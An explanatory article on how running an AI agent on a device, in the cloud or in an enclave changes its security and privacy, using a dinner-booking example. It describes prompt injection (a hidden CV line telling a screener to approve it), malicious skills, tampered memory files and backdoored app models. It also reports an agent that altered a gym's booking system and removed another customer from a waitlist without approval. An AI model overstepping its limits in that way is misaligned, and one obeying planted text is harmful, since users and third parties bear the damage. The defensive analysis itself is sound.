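# On-device, cloud and enclave execution: how the place where an AI agent runs changes its security

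## The parts of an agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, calling software tools, keeping a memory and acting for a user over many steps. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with.

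Some of an agent's parts can run on the user's phone or laptop, some on a provider's ordinary servers, and some inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Where each part runs affects who can read the user's data, who can change what the agent does, and whether the company behind the model can notice misuse and stop it. In its notice, NIST asked industry how the threats vary when components run on an organisation's own premises, in the cloud or "at the edge", meaning on or near the user's own equipment.

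### One dinner, five parts

In June 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green gave the example of an agent arranging a business dinner for six on the blog Cryptography Engineering. The agent has to find an evening when everyone is in town and a restaurant where all of them can eat, including Mike, who is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. Then it has to find a free table, book it, mark the calendar and tell the guests. The facts for the early steps are scattered through the user's texts, emails, contacts and notes. The agent can search these afresh for each job, or it can read them continuously and keep a digest of useful facts. Both methods can do the same work, but the digest is a new file and could be very sensitive, since the messages that mention Mike's allergy may also mention that he is having an affair.

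*SafeHarness* (2026), a design for securing agents, represents an agent as $(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{H})$: the model, its tools, the environment in which the tools act (files, databases, the network) and the harness, which is the ordinary software that runs the loop. At step $k$ the harness gives the model a context $c_k$, which is all the text the model has to work from. The model returns a response $r_k = \mathcal{M}(c_k)$. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and puts the result into the next context, $c_{k+1}$. The model only turns text into text, so when the dinner agent checks the calendar, the model writes a request for a calendar search and the harness carries it out.

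Much of an agent's security therefore depends on the harness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a prompt builder, a parser that interprets the model's replies, a tool dispatcher, a loader for add-on skills, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. In the locally installed programs the paper describes, every component runs with the user's full privileges, and no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them. If the parser drops the model's refusal of a dangerous request, for example, the refusal gives no protection.

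The last two parts are memory and credentials. Memory is whatever the harness stores between steps and between sessions, such as the transcript so far and the digest of facts about the guests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, treats memory as a separate component. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that open the user's mailbox or an account on a booking site.

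Engineers can separate these parts. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this in its hosted agent service, as *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. The first version kept the session log, the harness and the workspace for running code in one container, with access tokens alongside code that the model had written. That exposed the tokens to prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In the rebuilt version, the tokens for custom tools are stored in a separate vault. A proxy fetches them and makes the outside call, so the harness never handles them.

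### A local agent may have a distant model

In the standard set-up of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness runs on the user's laptop and the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that Claude Code "runs locally", which is true only of the harness. Every prompt and output crosses the network, encrypted in transit. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, though some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. The program also keeps a plain-text transcript on the laptop for 30 days by default. A dinner agent built this way would leave the guests' messages both on the laptop and with Anthropic.

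By default, Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a safety blocklist before it fetches a web page, even when another company supplies the model.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers while code execution and sensitive files stay on infrastructure the customer controls. Anything a tool returns to the loop, including any file contents, still goes to Anthropic's servers, because the model can only use results that enter its context.

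OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own machine, can use a model on that machine or a hosted one. OpenClaw's *Local models* describes a set-up in which either the hosted or the local model comes first and the other is the fallback. The program switches models turn by turn when a provider returns an error, so the place where the model runs can change partway through a task.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Files and tool execution |
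|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a laptop, standard set-up | Anthropic's servers | Laptop | Laptop |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers | Virtual machine run by Anthropic | The same virtual machine |
| Managed Agents with a self-hosted workspace | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers | Customer's infrastructure |
| OpenClaw with a hosted model | Hosting company's servers | User's machine | User's machine |
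| OpenClaw with a local model | User's machine | User's machine | User's machine |

A "local agent" has a harness that runs on the user's device, but private text is processed there only if the agent also uses a "local model". Only the last row of the table has a local model, and even there the agent may still send searches and messages off the device.

### The three placements

When part of an agent runs on the user's device, no outside company needs to see the data that part handles, but the device limits how large a model it can use. Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026. The larger has 20 billion parameters and activates between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time. For agentic tool use, Apple relies on its most capable server model instead.

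Ordinary cloud inference runs the model on a provider's servers, where the provider's software can read the data. Providers encrypt incoming traffic and their disks, but the model has to work on readable text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, notes that a cloud company that controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can therefore read both the user's context and the model's weights.

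An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, uses hardware to isolate the code and data inside it from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. It can be as small as one component of a program, as with Intel's SGX, or as large as a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chip, where most of the computation for large models happens. Before a device sends anything to an enclave, it can require remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the enclave is running.

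Apple's assistant Siri shows how the placements combine. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* says that Siri's harness, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, coordinates an index of personal data, the contents of the screen and tools that act inside apps. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the model for agentic tasks runs separately in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors with enclave features, under software that Apple controls. A dinner agent built this way would take messages from a phone and reason about them inside an enclave in a Google data centre.

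An enclave protects only what is inside it. Forough and colleagues stress that even when the model runs inside, memory services, tool interfaces and the path between processor and graphics chip may lie partly outside. Some information also escapes through side channels, which reveal it indirectly through timing, size, memory traffic or similar effects. For example, someone who cannot read the dinner messages may still learn something from how long the replies take.

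### What can go wrong, and who could cause it

Data exposure means that someone reads Mike's messages, the digest of facts or the user's passwords without permission. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the model, the harness, the memory or a tool's result, such as an altered search result that steers the party to a particular restaurant. Provider oversight is the model provider's ability to detect and block misuse or misbehaviour, cut off access and correct the model. Losing it mostly harms people other than the user. OpenClaw's documentation warns that local models lack hosted providers' safety filters, whereas the web version of Claude Code routes all outbound traffic through a proxy that Anthropic uses for audit logging and abuse prevention.

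Privacy and oversight conflict here because the access that would let an employee read the dinner messages is often the same access that lets the provider detect fraud. Which matters more depends largely on whom the user, or the public, has reason to fear.

| Adversary | Position | What could happen to the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Controls no machine, but can send an email or publish a page that the agent reads | Planted text makes the agent send out private details |
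| Malware on the device | Runs beside the agent on the user's machine | It copies transcripts, stored facts and credentials |
| Other cloud customers | Run their own programs on shared hardware | They pick up traces of the conversation |
| Provider staff | Administer the model service and its logs | They read the messages or change the agent's instructions |
| Data-centre operator | Controls the physical machines and the hypervisor | It reads or alters unprotected memory |
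| Government with a legal order | Can compel the companies involved | It obtains stored records or forces a change to the system |
| The user as misuser | Holds the account and gives the orders | The user turns the agent against the guests |
| The agent itself | Holds whatever permissions the user granted | It gets the table by means nobody approved |

The provider and the data-centre operator are often the same company, but the Apple arrangement shows why they need separate rows. The government row is based partly on speculation and partly on existing law. Green points to the UK's Technical Capability Notices, which let the British government demand that providers change their systems, possibly affecting devices worldwide.

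As for the agent itself, ASD (2026) relayed a case in August that resembles a restaurant booking. An AI assistant modified an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD treats the case as goal misalignment, and running the same agent on a laptop or in an enclave would not have changed what it chose to do. NIST also counts the behaviour of uncompromised models among the security risks of agents.

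### Why a chatbot's threat model is not enough

A threat model is a structured description of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what defences it has. NIST's *threat modeling* entry calls the practice a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond, and whether that response was good enough.

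The answers change once a system can act. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, distinguishes agents from conventional chatbots by their side effects, since an agent may modify files, run commands and call outside services. The assets it lists for protection include credentials, memory and the audit logs that show what happened. Zhang and colleagues found that three boundaries dominate the flow of data through OpenClaw, and the dinner agent would cross all of them. They lie where the user's input enters the core of the program, where the core passes work to a tool, and where the agent communicates over the network. For each boundary, the researchers asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows and which component stands between the two.

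The theft of an agent's context becomes more dangerous over time because conversation histories, retrieved documents and stored facts accumulate across sessions, often with no set limit. A single break-in could expose years of correspondence as well as the current request. Stolen credentials add a further danger because the thief can use them to open the user's mailbox directly, without the agent.

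The deepest difference between an agent and conventional cloud software is that text from strangers can steer an agent. In conventional cloud software, Forough and colleagues argue, fixed code decides what happens and the data stays separate from it. In an agent, the model picks the next tool call based on everything in its context, including an email from someone the user has never met. This is hard to fix because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, explains David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a screening system to approve it, and the system might comply. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats data as a command, by keeping the two apart. David C, in *Prompt injection is not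 SQL injection*, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix. Planted text can also reach an agent through web search, as ASD notes, and the dinner agent needs some kind of search to find a table.

Forough and colleagues base their threat model on five layers of an agent and nine security goals. The table applies these layers to the dinner example and lists the goals that enclaves help with most directly.

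| Layer | In the dinner example | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in texts, emails and search results | Input confidentiality |
| Planning | Working out the evening and the restaurant | Model confidentiality, execution integrity |
| Memory | Holding the transcript and the facts about guests | Memory confidentiality |
| Action | Searching, booking, sending invitations | Tool-call integrity, execution integrity |
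| Coordination | Dealing with a guest's own agent | Message authenticity, provenance, in part freshness |

Execution integrity means that the code and its running state are what the user intended to trust. Tool-call integrity means that nobody running the infrastructure has altered a request on its way to a tool. Provenance records where a message or result came from, and freshness ensures that it is not a replay of an old one. The ninth goal, side-channel resistance, applies to every layer, and the survey treats it as an open problem.

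The survey also sorts attackers into four classes: an external attacker, a compromised fellow customer, a malicious infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. Enclaves mainly protect against the infrastructure operator. An external attacker can still plant text that causes an agent inside an enclave to leak data through its own messages and tool calls.

The nine goals cover two of the three harms. Four concern exposure (the three kinds of confidentiality, plus side-channel resistance), five concern tampering, and none concerns provider oversight. Forough and colleagues describe the goals as deliberately narrower than full agent safety, and warn that an enclave will faithfully execute an agent with an unsafe objective. For example, a user could have the dinner agent defraud its guests even with all nine goals met.

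## Running the agent on the user's own device

Suppose the dinner agent runs entirely on the user's laptop, with OpenClaw as the harness and an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run or change it. The harness searches the texts, emails and calendar, puts the useful passages into the model's context and sends that context to the program running the model on the same machine. No model provider receives the messages about Mike's allergy or his affair, or keeps the prompts for 30 days. The restaurant search, the booking and the invitations still have to leave the laptop.

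A fallback model can undo the privacy benefit of running the agent locally. OpenClaw's developers advise users to keep hosted models configured even when they run their own, so if the local model crashes while the agent is comparing calendars, the next turn may go to a cloud company with the guests' messages in its context. The developers call a local-only set-up the strongest option for privacy, but without a fallback the agent will sometimes stop.

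### What collects on the laptop

Data that would have gone to a provider now builds up in one folder. OpenClaw's developers warn in *Secrets, storage, and logs* that users should assume anything in the program's folder may contain secrets or private data. For the dinner agent, the laptop would hold roughly the following.

| Item on the device | What it holds in the dinner example |
|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Quoted messages from guests, search results, anything the user pasted in |
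| Memory and instruction files | Mike's allergy, who is free when, how freely the agent may act |
| Credentials | The WhatsApp login, access tokens for outside tools, the account for any hosted model |
| Tool workspaces | Leftover copies of files that the agent opened |
| Model weights | A public file, unless the model is proprietary |

According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, OpenClaw stores keys and access tokens in plain text, along with two files that shape the agent's behaviour. SOUL.md sets out its personality and rules, and MEMORY.md holds what it has learned.

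While the model runs, the laptop's working memory contains another copy of the conversation. The model keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for every new word. In *AgenTEE*, a design for protecting agents on Arm devices, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who can read this cache may be able to reconstruct the instructions it was computed from.

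### Who can reach it

Ordinary operating systems protect files mainly by user account. OpenClaw's developers recommend permissions that let only the owner's account open the folder containing the agent's transcripts, which keeps out someone with a separate login on a family computer. These permissions don't stop a malicious program that the owner launches by mistake, because it runs under the owner's account. Any process with access to the file system can read the transcripts, so OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat disk access as the boundary of trust.

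They also suggest running the agent under its own account, which puts a barrier between the agent's files and malware in the owner's account. This works less well for the dinner agent, which needs the owner's messages, contacts and calendar, so the owner has to give the agent's account access to the data that most needs protection.

Full-disk encryption, which they also recommend, keeps a thief from reading the data on a laptop stolen while it is switched off. Once the owner has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for every program with permission to open them, and for anyone who picks up the unlocked laptop.

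Phones separate apps more strictly than desktop computers do. Android and iOS give each app its own storage and by default stop other apps from opening it, so a malicious game cannot simply read the agent's memory file. But an agent that arranges dinners has to read data from several apps, and the data it copies into its own memory is then stored in one place. The operating system also enforces the separation between apps, so malware that takes over the operating system can read everything the system can.

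For the maker of a proprietary model, the owner of the device may be the adversary. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025, including ten earlier surveys. In one of the studies it covers, researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In another, an automated tool got the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps to work outside those apps, despite protections such as encryption and scrambled code. These were mostly small models for narrow jobs, but language models have the same problem, because a phone has to hold the weights in usable form at some point to run them. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so there is no need to steal them, though someone may still want to alter them.

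### Two cases from 2026

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken an OpenClaw user's whole set-up. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords and files and sends them to whoever controls it. This one took an access token for the agent's gateway, the private key the device used to identify itself, SOUL.md and the memory files. The OECD's record of AI incidents covers the theft in an entry dated 16 February, *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026).

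The infostealer collected OpenClaw's files in a broad search by file type and folder name, without a component built for OpenClaw. The attacker therefore may not have targeted the victim for using the agent. Hudson Rock expects malware developers to add dedicated modules soon.

Hudson Rock gave no evidence that anyone had used the stolen token or the key, and the token would let an attacker connect to the agent remotely only if the owner had left it reachable from outside. The company inferred that the memory files held private messages and calendar events, partly because SOUL.md contained an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. That inference seems reasonable, since the memory is meant to collect such things.

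Hudson Rock did not say whether the victim's model ran locally or in the cloud. The harness writes these files to the user's disk either way. If the model ran in the cloud, moving it onto the laptop would have removed the provider's copy of the conversations, but the infostealer would still have taken much the same data.

In the second case the model itself was local. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, and other programs can send it requests over a network. In *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026), the data security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could obtain parts of its memory without a password, including users' prompts, conversation histories and keys for other services. If a coding agent used the server to run its model, the contents of the files it read were also at risk. Cyera reported no actual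 theft, and Ollama's developers have issued a fix.

Researchers disagree about whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, which affects how many people this endangered. Cyera says it does, and counts about 300,000 servers exposed to the internet. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study carried out with the internet-scanning company Censys, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If SentinelLABS is right, strangers on the internet can't reach Ollama on a laptop unless somebody has changed the default setting.

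Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries, and nearly half of them advertised the ability to call tools. About a third ran on the machines of large cloud companies. A "self-hosted" model may therefore run in a data centre, with the user responsible for securing it.

### Changing what the agent does

Someone who can read the agent's files can often edit them too. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md and MEMORY.md into the model's context at startup, so *ASTELD* treats any change to them as a lasting change to the agent. An intruder with disk access or a malicious add-on could make such a change. A false line about someone's allergy, for example, would be loaded every time the agent started until somebody noticed it.

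Attackers can get in more easily through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, because users install them willingly. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The harness places the instructions in the model's context. A skill for booking restaurants might explain how to search a particular site and fill in its form. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), as of March 2026 OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or comparing the files with a list of expected hashes. The skills ran with the same privileges as the user's agent.

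Attackers have used agent skills to spread malware. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one such campaign. Running the model locally would not have prevented this, because the skills delivered the malware to the computer itself.

The public registry of skills gives users little help in avoiding the bad ones. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills in June 2026, nearly twice as many as in March. Almost 78% had no stars or comments. Of the skills they could analyse, 85% contained text suggesting privileged actions, such as running commands or using credentials. Most of these are presumably harmless, since useful skills often have to take such actions.

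Three automated scanners check the registry, but they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. To test the scanners, two reviewers judged 180 skills by hand without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences. They decided that 69 deserved human attention, a broader category than malware. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they drew the sample, and found that the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved attention and the worst caught 22%. Those rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the 276 were only the skills whose exact files the researchers could reproduce.

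The weights are a third target, even when they are public. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single critical parameter ruined a language model's output. A change that leaves the model apparently healthy is more worrying. In a 2021 study covered by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers altered the models in 54 of 116 real Android apps so that they behaved normally until a chosen trigger appeared. In a later study, researchers compromised about 82% of 320 apps by changing the code that prepares images for the models, without altering the models.

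These experiments predate most local agents and concern much simpler models, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenClaw. But an attacker who can modify an app or a model file before the user installs it can still choose how it will behave.

Research on protecting models on devices has mostly aimed to protect the company's model from the user. Of the 44 defence papers in the review, 27 deal with the developer's intellectual property, 10 with private data, and only three with the integrity of the model or its results. Only five of the 44 concern language models.

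### What signatures and attestation can show

The basic defence against altered weights is a digital signature. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The laptop computes the hash again and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has altered the weights since then, the check fails. The same method works for skills and the harness.

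A signature identifies the publisher and shows that the file is unchanged. It cannot show that the file is safe, because the author of a malicious skill can sign it too. A provenance record also shows where a file came from, which inputs went into it and which system built it. A user could use this record to check that a compressed version of a model derives from the original and did not gain a hidden trigger in the process.

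Memory files are harder to protect because the agent is supposed to change them. If the harness signed each new version of MEMORY.md, the signature would expose edits by other programs, but not a false fact that the harness itself recorded after the agent read a misleading email.

All of these checks also depend on the software that performs them. Malware that controls the laptop could switch them off or report that they had passed. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement, and another party compares it with an approved value.

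Microsoft's security staff combine the two approaches in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, guidance from September 2026 for organisations that run models in places such as factories, hospitals and shops. They use attestation to decide whether to trust the running system, and provenance to decide whether to trust the components it loads. They require both because an approved system can still load a poisoned model, and checking a model's provenance doesn't show whether the machine running it has been compromised.

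In this scheme, the owner of a sensitive asset withholds it until the machine supplies evidence that it is in an approved state. A model company, for example, might release the key to its weights only on that condition. Access must be renewed, and it lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state, because a machine can be compromised after passing an earlier check. An offline machine cannot receive new rules or learn that an approval has been revoked, so it has to verify and enforce locally. Microsoft advises postponing risky operations if the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence.

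The scheme suits a hospital better than a personal laptop. A hospital has a security team, and its model supplier has a commercial reason to demand evidence. Someone who downloads an open-weight model at home usually has no outside party checking anything, and a possibly compromised laptop's report on its own security is of little use.

A machine can pass every check and still run an agent that a stranger's email has misled. Microsoft's staff therefore also want a program outside the model to check each action against fixed rules, and to approve it and release credentials only if the rules allow. Such a program could let an agent that books dinners reserve a table for six but stop it from forwarding the user's mailbox.

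### AgenTEE: separate enclaves on an Arm device

Phones have had enclaves for years, but they are too small to run an agent. Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world for sensitive code. The secure world gets a fixed share of memory, which device makers mostly reserve for their own small services, such as copy protection for films. Android's protected virtual machines have more room, but Abdollahi and colleagues object that they rely on Android's hypervisor to isolate them, so a flaw in the hypervisor could expose them.

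Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) lets a device run confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The device can create as many realms on demand as its available memory allows, and the hardware stops both the operating system and the hypervisor from reading them. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, checks what the hypervisor does.

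This shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to work. The monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which no longer needs to be trusted.

AgenTEE gives each part of an agent its own realm. In the dinner example, the harness, the model and a booking company's app would have one each. Setting them up takes several steps:

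1. Each company loads a public starting image, with nothing secret in it, into its realm.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and presents an attestation token signed by the monitor.
3. If the measurement matches the software it expects, the company sends the secret part, such as weights, a system prompt or agent code.
4. The realms verify one another and exchange data through shared memory that the operating system cannot read.

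An ordinary app outside the realms passes the user's requests in and shows the replies.

That last detail limits what the design does for the user. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices, including the ordinary operating system, while the companies trust neither the operating system nor each other. Malware that took over Android could not read the model's working memory or rewrite the harness inside its realm, but it could still watch the user type, read the replies on the screen and copy the guests' texts from an ordinary messaging app. The realms would also hide a company's agent code from the phone's owner, who might have good reasons to inspect it. The design does not cover physical attacks or side channels.

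No device with CCA was on sale when the team published in April 2026, so they tested the design on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer, using prototype software in place of the missing hardware. They built a chatbot and a trip planner and ran each with two small models, GPT2-Medium and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. For comparison, they ran the harness and model as two ordinary processes and as two ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median time for a complete query, rounded to the nearest second.

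| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93 s | 96 s | 98 s |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 278 s | 285 s | 290 s |
| Trip planner, GPT2-Medium | 164 s | 169 s | 171 s |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462 s | 473 s | 485 s |

AgenTEE took less than 5.15% longer than ordinary processes and less than 2.53% longer than ordinary virtual machines, so much of the extra time came from using virtual machines at all. The tests covered only the exchange between harness and model, in two realms. They did not measure a third realm for an outside app, which the dinner agent would need to make its booking.

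Isolation appears to add little overhead, but eight minutes for one answer from a very small model is far too slow for daily use. Most of the delay comes from the weak board and from running the model on its main processor. Phones and laptops normally speed models up with a graphics chip or a neural processor, but AgenTEE cannot yet protect these. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a coming extension to CCA to allow it. Until they can test that, we can infer little from the 5.15% figure about the overhead of protecting an agent that uses an accelerator.

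### What size of model fits, and what it costs

Memory is usually the first limit. A model with $N$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bits, needs about

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes for its weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes, more than most laptops can spare. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, brings this down to about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The context needs memory as well, and an agent's context grows as it reads messages and tool results.

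In August 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA matched models to its graphics cards in *Install a local-first AI agent*. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each of those models at 4 bits.

| Graphics memory | Recommended model | Approximate weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 GB | Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 2 GB |
| 12–16 GB | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion, or Gemma 4, 12 billion | 4.5–6 GB |
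| 24 GB or more | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 13.5 GB |

NVIDIA recommends a context window of at least 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw, and 64,000 or more if memory allows. SentinelLABS's scans suggest that people were already using models of similar size. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the recorded compression formats used 4 bits.

OpenClaw's developers recommend much more powerful hardware than NVIDIA, which sells graphics cards, does. In May 2026 they said that running an agent comfortably takes two fully equipped Mac Studios or an equivalent graphics machine, at about $30,000 or more. They say a single 24-gigabyte card handles only lighter prompts, and slowly. The two recommendations are compatible if NVIDIA's describes what will run and OpenClaw's describes what will run well, but few people will spend $30,000 to keep everyday messages private.

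Small models struggle most with long tasks that use many tools. A small model may answer a short question properly but, given a full agent prompt, produce tool calls that the harness cannot interpret. It may also lose part of the context, such as the message about the peppercorns. OpenClaw's developers suggest a lean mode, which shortens the prompt by dropping the browser, the scheduler and the messaging tool, the three heaviest default tools. Without the browser and the messaging tool, the dinner agent could still work out who is free on Thursday, but it would struggle to find a table or tell the guests. The developers' last resort is to turn off all tools, so that the model can only chat.

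Smaller models also weaken security. OpenClaw's developers warn that small or heavily compressed models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and recommend the largest version the hardware can hold. A user who moves the dinner agent onto a cheap laptop to keep messages from a provider may therefore make it easier for a stranger to trick the agent into sending them out.

Even Apple, which designs both the chips and the software of its devices, leaves agentic tool use to a model on a server.

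## Ordinary cloud inference: what the provider, other customers and the network can learn

If the local model is too weak to arrange the dinner, the user can keep the harness on the laptop and connect it to a larger model on a provider's servers. The harness then sends the provider the current context at every step, including whatever it has found about Mike. A twenty-step task takes twenty requests, most of which repeat text from earlier ones.

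### From the laptop to the answer

Each request travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. That protection ends at the server that decrypts the request, and the server may belong to a contractor. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, to decrypt requests sent to OpenAI's American or European regional addresses, and the decryption happens inside the chosen region. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi sees only encrypted data, but the text about Mike's allergy is readable on Cloudflare's server.

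The provider's automated classifiers also scan the text for signs of misuse. Because an agent's requests repeat so much, providers also save the key-value cache from one request to speed up the next. OpenAI may store it encrypted on the GPU servers for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives the same limit for Gemini models. Google keeps the cache in memory and, for some models, moves part of it to encrypted storage when the memory fills up. Customers can turn off the storage or all caching.

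After the reply reaches the laptop, OpenAI can still hold copies in two places. Its abuse monitoring logs may contain the prompts, the responses and the classifiers' results for up to 30 days. It also stores "application state", the data a feature needs to continue a task. The Responses interface saves this for at least 30 days by default, and the agents interface saves it until the customer deletes it, which may be long after the logs are gone.

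Tools that the provider supplies make further copies of the data. If the dinner agent runs on Google's platform and searches for restaurants with Google Maps, Google stores the prompt, context and output for 30 days. If the agent uses Google Search, Google stores the queries and context for up to three days. Customers who use these tools cannot turn off the storage, though Google offers a different search tool for those who need zero retention. OpenAI warns that when an agent calls another company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends.

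### What three providers keep

The strictest retention rules now apply to some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models, for which the company keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. The company keeps this data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in some circumstances, such as after an automated system flags the content. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

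Google's rules depend on the model and the contract. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that Google logs prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier detects suspicious activity. It may then keep them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement are exempt by default.

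| Service | What the company keeps by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | Prompts and responses in abuse logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's agents interface | The same logs, plus application state | State stays until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts that a classifier flags | Up to 90 days |
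| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

The last row involves two companies because Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share the logged data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud, so sharing may mean giving Anthropic access to the data there. Either way, a user who rents a model through a reseller has to read both companies' terms.

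Consumer chats follow different rules. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. But if the user has allowed training on new chats, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years.

### What zero data retention means

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) defines zero data retention as not keeping a customer's prompts or the model's responses once the provider has processed the request. OpenAI offers it only to business customers it approves. The provider's software still reads the text while the request is running, so zero retention does not protect against an insider or intruder who can see into the server at that moment.

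Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. The 24-hour cache can remain in use, and the agents interface is not eligible for zero retention. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which reveal much less than the prompts but are still records about the customer. It may also store inputs and outputs where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

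OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to zero retention for their strongest models in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for business customers with OpenAI's plan to look for patterns of misuse without holding readable data. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention with the Fable models for a limited time, while it introduces a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

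### A court overrides the delete button

Several news organisations, including the New York Times, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused their request that OpenAI preserve all the logs. She asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that keeping everything would conflict with users' wishes and many privacy laws, and it did not commit to setting the deleted chats aside.

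On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright.

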